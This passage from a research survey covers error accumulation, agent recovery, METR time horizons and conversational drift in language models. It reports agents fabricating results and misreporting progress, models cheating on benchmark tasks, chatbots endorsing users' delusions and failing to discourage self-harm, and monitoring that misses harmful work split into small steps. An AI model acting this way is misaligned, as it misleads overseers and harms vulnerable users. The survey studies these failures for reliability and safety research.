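The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, which Lean can't detect. The effort succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a graph of the theorem statements and helped agents choose what to prove next. A researcher also gave occasional instructions about priorities. Lean can stop false steps from accumulating, but it accepts a valid proof of an irrelevant theorem. Even the final result needed a separate comparison to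 confirm that the agents had proved the standard statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The specialised platform was not essential. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof with general tools and a shared database. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that formalising the theorem with the new models took 30 hours. Lean still checked the proofs in all these runs.

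### When no exact checker exists

Most writing can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. Voting is also harder to apply, because two good essays won't match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model would also make errors. They also leave open how to handle steps that call for new ideas, where there may be no single right answer to converge on.

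A checker that misses 1% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one still reduces the error rate about a hundredfold if the model retries each rejected step. A model that is 99% accurate per step then has an even chance of completing about 6,900 steps without an error, instead of 69. Further retries don't remove the remaining errors, because the checker has already accepted them.

Limits on behaviour are also difficult to check because nobody has a formal definition of, for example, information that could help someone make a weapon. The checker is therefore usually another model or a person. Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting work into tiny steps makes each one easier to audit and restrict. But a harmful project can consist of individually harmless steps, and a checker that sees only one at a time could approve them all.

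Suppose a model breaks a limit in one answer out of 10,000, and a checker that reads each answer before the user does is estimated to miss 1% of breaches. If that estimate holds for the model's own breaches, one answer in a million breaks the limit and gets through. If the model tends to break the limit in unusual text that also confuses the checker, the checker might miss half of them, and one answer in 20,000 would get through. To find out which miss rate is closer to the truth, the developer needs examples of the model's own breaches, and collecting a hundred takes about a million answers.

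## Do current models make more mistakes after making one?

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ and the three-state model both use assumed error rates. Long outputs will turn out worse than those calculations suggest if a model errs more often once its prefix contains its own mistakes, and better if it usually corrects them. Researchers have measured both tendencies, in arithmetic exercises and in agents that operate real software.

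### Mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running sum and reports the new sum. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was wrong, so an earlier mistake isn't counted again. For example, if the sum should be 40 but the model has written 41, and the next word is worth 7, then 48 is correct.

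In tests where Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered without writing out their reasoning, all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

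Accuracy could fall over a long conversation because longer contexts are harder to handle, or because the model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone reduces accuracy. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

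Larger models handled long histories better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of models' useful ability to pick up patterns from examples in their prompt, which also leads them to continue a pattern of mistakes.

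The marking is flawed because a model that corrected the running sum would be marked wrong for that turn. This probably matters little here, because to correct the sum the model would have to add up all the earlier words in one go, and without written working even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six.

Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for much longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in its context, which removed older mistakes. This works because the model needs only the latest sum to continue, which isn't true of most tasks. Telling models to recheck their earlier sums worked less well. Gemma models improved at first, but the rechecking filled up their context and they then got worse faster. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

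### What reasoning changes

The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their earlier answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step didn't stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue patterns in its context. The second is that the reasoning from earlier turns is removed from the context, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. They read some of the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier answers, which is consistent with the second explanation.

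The immunity applies to mistakes in earlier turns, and they tested it only on Qwen3. When Yang, Lee and colleagues inserted wrong solutions into a model's current reasoning, reasoning models often failed to recover. So a model may ignore a wrong answer it gave in an earlier turn but still follow a wrong step in its current reasoning.

Reasoning also lets a model do much more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table is calculated from the list length under LeCun's assumptions.

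| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate per addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models all date from 2025 and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the counts are probably too low for current models. The task may also become a poor test of long work, because a network could in theory learn to add a whole list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. No model they tried could multiply even two matrices without writing out its working.

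### Failures that differ from run to run

Self-conditioning happens within a single run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same question at least 30 times to see whether it failed in the same way each time. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

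Suppose an agent must fix a program that has to pass two tests, and each attempt passes one test on average. If the same test fails every time, the error is 0.5 and all of it is bias, so the incoherence is 0. If each test fails in a random half of the attempts, the error is still 0.5, but bias² and variance are 0.25 each, so the incoherence is 50%. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use KL divergence instead of squared differences. Bias² is then the divergence from the right answer to the model's average distribution, and variance is the mean divergence from that average to each run's distribution.

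The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and safety questions. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so for these the researchers measured only how much the answers varied. That variation also rose with length.

Difficulty could explain the pattern, since models write more about harder questions. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, splitting each question's samples at the median reasoning length or, for software repairs, at the median number of actions. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

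That removes differences between questions but doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency. A run may be long because something went wrong early and the model kept trying to fix it. This explanation is supported by the finding that giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, while longer reasoning that models produced on their own was associated with much more incoherence.

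Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors stayed as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of very capable AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from inconsistency, so a model with high incoherence can still have a few consistent failures, and those could be the most serious.

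Failures that differ between runs are compatible with self-conditioning. If a random early mistake affects the rest of a run, errors will be consistent within each run but differ between runs. Sampling several runs and taking a vote can then remove many of the errors, but not bias.

### How often agents repair their errors

In the running-sum task, the model gets no feedback when it makes a mistake, but an agent often does, since a wrong click opens the wrong page. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how often agents use this feedback. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake at the next step, and three steps later it had reopened the airline's site.

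They took recordings of agents from two public collections, one of desktop and browser tasks and one of web tasks, and dropped those with incomplete or inconsistent annotations. This left 1,259 runs, including successful ones. GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every mark, though they could see the models' labels. An error counted as recovered if the agent later removed it or worked around it without outside help.

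Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or just over half. The last column of the table is calculated from the totals.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

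Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from a larger share of them, so it left a third as many unrepaired. The difference in recovery was about as large on tasks where all three desktop agents made errors. The GPT-5 figure isn't comparable because the tasks and the agent software were different. The GPT-5 recordings also lacked screenshots, which may have made some recoveries harder to confirm.

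Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one recovery took 78 steps. But it helped much only when agents recovered from every error. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors was no better than recovering from none, probably because those runs contained at least two errors each, including one that was never repaired.

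After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues think that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another possible explanation is that some types of error are easy to recover from whenever they occur. These figures measure how often agents recover from errors, not whether a first error makes a second more likely.

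Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They found something like self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third. But the agents' histories weren't controlled as they were in the arithmetic task, so they couldn't tell whether earlier errors caused the later ones.

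Smaller models recover much less often. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks in which an agent calls software functions over several turns. GPT-5.6 Terra judged all the runs, successful or not, and the results are averages over three rounds of judging. About 84% of runs contained an error. The model later recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that had any. On the benchmark that simulates customer service, it corrected every error in only 3.37% of the runs that had any.

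Li and Cai's rates look far worse than those of Duan and colleagues, but part of the gap may come from how the two papers count errors. Duan and colleagues count a string of failed attempts at the same thing as one error, while Li and Cai count every wrong step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3-8B's errors but hardly changed how often it recovered from them. Li and Cai's method, which adds practice at recovering, raised both recovery rates to less than three percentage points above those from ordinary reinforcement learning. Avoiding errors and recovering from them are therefore partly separate skills, and recovering seems harder to train, at least in a model of this size.

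### Where failed runs go wrong

Wang and colleagues also traced when each error began in their 95 failed runs, most of which contained evidence against the error. The first fault typically came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. In 42% of runs, the first fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, it was a fabrication, such as the result of a search the agent never did.

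Agents kept reusing the faulty plan or belief in 74 of the 95 runs. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the faulty belief. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the assumption behind it, so the same problem recurred in another form. This resembles auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as fact.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent from outside their sample. It worked in a simulated company and had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Turner in the company chat, and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

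The sample and its labels have several weaknesses. The runs came from two public collections of failures. Wang and colleagues annotated them in batches until their budget ran out, and left out the longest logs. A separate instance of Claude read each run, and nobody compared its answers with human answers to the same questions. One collection already had human labels for the decisive mistake. Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of that label in 59% of cases, and usually placed it earlier where the two differed.

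### How long a task models can finish

Counting errors and repairs is laborious, and it doesn't show how long a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. For each agent, it fits a logistic curve relating success to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

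Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the newest models can do nearly all the tasks. The suite contains few very long tasks, and the human times for these are often estimates. The results also depend on the statistical modelling. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, recent horizons fell by up to 20%.

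Cheating has since become a larger problem than either. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, on which some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. One reason may be that an agent can find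 a bug by running a test but gets no error message when it chooses a bad research question.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates differed greatly by kind of task, at 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). People still did some of the error recovery on longer jobs. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI's September figures, reported by Fortune (2026).

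A longer horizon could come from fewer errors or from better recovery, and you can't tell which from the horizon alone. Duan and colleagues found improvements in both when they compared the two Claude models.

### Whether success falls exponentially with length

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a rule for METR's data. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Ord suggested as an explanation that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This rule is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. Ord left open whether the rule would hold for other sets of tasks.

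Under the rule, an agent with a half-life of h should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of length h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, where the rule predicts 44 minutes. For o3, the figures were 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, where the rule predicts 30. Both models failed more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

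The table extends the GPT-5 figures to other task lengths. One column is based on a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon, and the other on a logistic curve through both of METR's points.

| Human time for the task | Success, constant failure rate | Success, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours | 6% | 25% |
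| 23 hours | 0.1% | 13% |

On long tasks, the logistic curve falls much more slowly. This is only weak evidence against Ord's rule, because METR chose the logistic shape in advance and the 80% figure comes from the fitted curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. If the failure rate were constant, GPT-5 should fail about 1% of two-minute tasks and 14% of thirty-minute ones, so the flat stretch is hard to reconcile with Ord's rule.

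A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a slower decline, as with LeCun's formula, so the slower decline doesn't mean that agents become more reliable as they work. OpenAI's figures of 79% and 25% suggest that tasks differ a lot in difficulty. The time a task takes a person is also only a rough substitute for the number of steps an agent takes, since an agent may do an hour of human work with one command but need forty attempts at something a person does in a minute.

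The choice of curve also affects estimates at high reliability. GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about two minutes if its failure rate is constant, but only on tasks of about 30 seconds if the logistic curve is right. Measuring this directly would take hundreds of short tasks with almost no marking errors, because if one task in a hundred were marked wrongly, marking errors would be as common as real failures.

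## Does a model's conduct change over long conversations?

Developers train chat models to behave in certain ways, such as urging a suicidal user to seek help, and this conduct could weaken during a conversation even if the model's arithmetic stays accurate. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the post's example, ChatGPT points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

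The post gives no figures and doesn't explain the cause, but there are at least three candidates. A long conversation contains more of the model's own replies, which the model may imitate. It also contains more of the user's messages, which may pull the model towards the user's view. Finally, any instructions at the start make up a smaller share of the prefix. In ordinary use, all three changes happen together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

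### Chat logs from 19 people

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Ten of them mostly used GPT-4o, and for eight the model was unknown. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion, meaning a belief that is impossible or highly implausible.

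Their statistical model treats each endorsement as a push towards further endorsements. The push fades by a fixed proportion with each turn, and pushes from several messages add up. For a chatbot's next message,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.57 + push from the user's endorsements + push from the chatbot's own

Here p is the chance that the message endorses a delusion, and −2.57 is the average baseline, which corresponds to a 7% chance. A push of 1 multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by about 2.7. A similar equation covers the user's messages. The table's pushes on the next and fifth messages are calculated from the fitted strengths and decay rates.

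| Influence | Half-life (turns) | Push on next message | Push on fifth message | Average push in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on itself | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| User on themselves | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

A user's endorsement of a delusion had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but almost none by the chatbot's fifth reply. The effects of the chatbot's own endorsements lasted longer, and the endorsements were frequent enough for these effects to accumulate. On average, they tripled the odds of another endorsement, and in a quarter of the chatbots' messages they multiplied the odds by more than seven. If a chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, the accumulated effect alone would raise the chance of another endorsement from 7% to about 80%.

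These results show which messages help predict later ones, but not what caused them. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbots' influence on users from their model, the fit became much worse, so the chatbots' messages help predict what users wrote next. That comparison doesn't test the chatbots' influence on themselves.

Factors that the equation omits could also look like self-influence. Suppose a user spends forty messages discussing a radio that they believe is contacting them, then asks about dinner. A chatbot that went along with the current topic, whatever it had said before, would endorse the delusion forty times and then stop. Its endorsements would still predict one another. The equation accounts for the user's endorsements, but a message such as "What did it mean by that?" may not count as one, so the fit could attribute the user's persistence to the chatbot. Saved memories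 or custom instructions could have the same effect. The labels may also add some persistence, because the labelling model saw the three preceding messages each time.

An experiment could change only the chatbot's earlier replies, as Kumaran and colleagues did on a small scale when they hid Gemma's first answer. Mehta and colleagues point out that running such an experiment on people at risk of delusions would be unethical. Researchers can instead replay a conversation to a model without a human participant.

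### The same history, five models

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a conversation of 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, and GPT-5 Instant wrote the replies. By the end, the model had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

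They then sent test messages to five models, preceded by none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it. In one message, Lee proposes to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each response from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help. The table gives the average scores for four of the models. The figures marked "about" are calculated from each model's overall average.

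| Model and score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, risk | 0.90 | about 1.7 | 2.08 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, risk | 0.33 | 0.04 | about 0 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, safety | 1.71 | 2.71 | about 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 |

The history made GPT-4o and Gemini riskier and GPT-5.2 and Claude safer. The fifth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was already risky, scoring 1.65 with no history, and its scores didn't change significantly. The averages for 116 turns include three extra test messages, which may account for part of the change in the last column, but the differences were also significant on the 12 messages that every model received at all three lengths.

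With no conversation history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. After 116 turns, it called itself "an emergent mind". GPT-5.2 became more cautious instead. Lee asked it for ways to test the simulation. With no history, it rejected the idea but suggested some perceptual tests. After 50 turns, it refused, explaining that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk.

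A longer conversation can also give a model more evidence that something is wrong. A first message about simulations might come from someone interested in philosophy, but fifty turns of Lee's conversation make that unlikely. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 received the same evidence and used it differently, which suggests that their training made the difference. Claude often stopped going along with the story, admitted that it had helped build it, and urged Lee to contact someone. But even Claude sometimes affirmed the story. In one reply, given the full conversation history, it warned Lee against recruiting followers but also assured him that "the ledger is real".

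The experiment has some limits. Nicholls and colleagues collected only one response for each combination of model, history and message, although repeats in two cases were mostly consistent. The raters didn't know which model had written a response, but they did know how much history it had received. GPT-5 Instant wrote all the earlier replies, so the other models were continuing text that only appeared to be their own. Because the history added replies, user messages and length at once, the experiment can't separate their effects. A control with 116 turns on an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would have helped.

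### Length and earlier replies

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them. They took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the real conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm. At each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and had GPT-5.1 judge its reply. For GPT-5.4, they also added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation.

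When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short history and 41.1% of the time with 350 more messages. To find out whether earlier chatbot replies explained such changes, Moore and colleagues fitted

chance of the behaviour = a + b × (added messages / 100) + c × (share of earlier replies with that behaviour / 10%)

If the model were only imitating earlier replies, b would be close to zero. Instead, each 100 added messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment to the user by about 6, and lowered attempts to discourage harm by about 4. The added messages had no clear effect on flattery or on helping a user cause harm.

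This suggests that imitation isn't the whole explanation, but b doesn't measure length alone, because the added messages include the user's and the equation doesn't account for what the user wrote. Most of the earlier replies came from GPT-4o, so c measures how far GPT-5.4 follows another model's behaviour. The judge also read the longer history, which could have affected its scores.

Newer models from the same company did better on the short histories, but progress wasn't steady. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of cases, the later GPT-4o in 50.3%, and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%.

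OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The second update trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation, which GPT-5.2 seemed to do with Lee.

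### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the change in models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They recorded activations while three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average for the roles from the average for its normal replies to get a direction they call the Assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual assistant character. They call movement away from that character persona drift.

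They then had other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness. Length alone therefore doesn't cause much drift, at least up to 15 turns.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because one can tell from a message about a software bug that the whole conversation is about coding. The model's earlier replies also partly shape the latest message. A user who has heard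 for ten turns that the model is waking up will ask different questions from one who hasn't.

One of their case studies shows that drift can reverse. A prompt told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information, and its replies moved away from the assistant end. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the replies moved back. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

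Across all the roles, distance from the assistant end after one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers on the next. But distance isn't harmful in itself. A model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant end.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum position along the axis:

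h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum position along it. If τ is 5 and a reply's position is 3, the formula adds 2 units along v. If the position is 6, nothing changes. Capping activations in several layers of the network cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

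Those prompts were short, and the evidence for long conversations comes from a few case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping on. In one, Qwen no longer encouraged a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind. The right minimum may also depend on the language, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums set on English text didn't transfer to other languages.

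### Models talking to themselves

The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between two copies of the model, with no human user. The copies began by discussing the philosophy of consciousness, went on to profuse gratitude, and often ended in spiritual themes, emoji or near-silence. According to an extract in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, nobody had intentionally trained Claude to do this. The state also appeared in automated tests where Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. According to the extract, this happened within 50 turns in about 13% of those interactions.

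Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift in conversations between two copies of a model to having an AI copy an image repeatedly until it becomes a caricature. A small tendency can grow quickly in such a loop, even if neither copy changes much in any one turn. If each reply gave a theme 10% more space than the one before, the theme's share would grow about 17-fold over 30 turns, unless it filled the whole reply first. But each copy's replies are also the other's user messages, so researchers can't use these conversations to separate the effect of a model imitating itself from the influence of its partner.

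The loop also depends on making the copies continue. When they could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. The topic of conversation also varies by model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later runs, in which Anthropic held 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether it was performing, and Haiku 4.5 discussed the conversation itself.

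### One kind of drift or several

"Drift" is best treated as a name for several processes that can look alike from outside, because no single cause explains every case. Length alone doesn't explain why therapy-like conversations drift more than coding ones, and imitation of earlier replies alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 stopped playing Anima. Drift also doesn't require a troubled user, since two copies of Claude talking to each other moved away from ordinary subjects.

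Length may still matter for some kinds of instruction. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, in which models lost a character assigned by the system prompt within a few turns because they gave that prompt less weight as the conversation grew. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal use "drift" to mean something different, a gradual loss of good behaviour as developers repeatedly modify a system or as its memory accumulates. They think this is probably not happening in current agents.

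Shortening the conversation history would help if old replies or length were the problem, but it would have removed the evidence that made GPT-5.2 more careful.

A short test can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's risk in long conversations. GPT-4o's risk score was 0.44 higher than GPT-5.2's with no history, and the gap was about 2.1 after 116 turns. Tests that start from a clean history also can't show whether a model recovers after saying something harmful. Mehta and colleagues want developers to measure this recovery separately.

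Replaying a long conversation only partly solves this problem. In *DelusionEval*, the model's reply to one message never becomes part of the history for the next, much as in teacher forcing. Every model gets the original replies instead, so the test can't show whether the model's own replies would have steered the conversation elsewhere or led to different failures. Some problems therefore appear only when the model continues from its own replies. In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to an internal model that could work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on this behaviour, and strengthened the model's safeguards before restoring access.

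## Why is it hard to bound what a model will do while it is being trained?

When developers find a failure, they usually train the model further to remove it. The new weights produce different text, so measurements of the old model may no longer apply. The developers may have to check from the beginning that any limit on behaviour holds for the new model.

### Limits on tokens, outputs and deployments

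A precise limit needs a set B of forbidden outputs, a distribution D of prompts and a number d. The behavioural bound is

P(y ∈ B) ≤ d

where y is a whole output that the model samples in response to a prompt from D.

This probability is an average over prompts, so a model can meet the bound for one group of users and break it for another. Suppose one prompt in ten million always leads to a forbidden output and the rest never do. The model meets a limit of one in a million, but could break it if somebody posts that prompt online and many people use it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a question, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used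 a second model's vocabulary to help generate test prompts, and its estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model.

A developer can set a limit for each token, each output or a whole deployment. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one breach in T tokens is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵀ.

| Length | Chance of at least one breach |
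|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.0001% |
| An answer of 1,000 tokens | 0.1% |
| An agent's run of 100,000 tokens | 9.5% |
| 1,000 such runs | almost 100% |

If breaches cluster, the figures are lower. The chance of at least one breach in 100,000 tokens can't exceed 10%, the sum of the chances for each token, regardless of how the breaches are related.

That calculation assumes that a breach happens at a particular token, but often no single token causes it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose combination of tool calls deletes important data. An agent might copy a folder to a new disk and then delete the original, which is routine but loses the data if the copy failed. Every token in both commands is harmless on its own, so a limit on individual tokens would not prevent the loss.

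For a deployment, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the total risk as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the chance that the i-th query produces the unwanted behaviour. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a limit of one breach in a million replies allows about 2,500 breaches a day. The risk also differs between users. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) uses a definition of reliability as the chance of completing a stated number of tasks without failure, and the answer depends on which tasks a user brings.

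### Each update changes the prefixes

Suppose we stop every output halfway and look at its prefix. The chance of a breach in the rest of the output is

Σ (chance that the model writes this prefix) × (chance of a breach after it)

with one term for every possible prefix. An update to the weights can change both factors.

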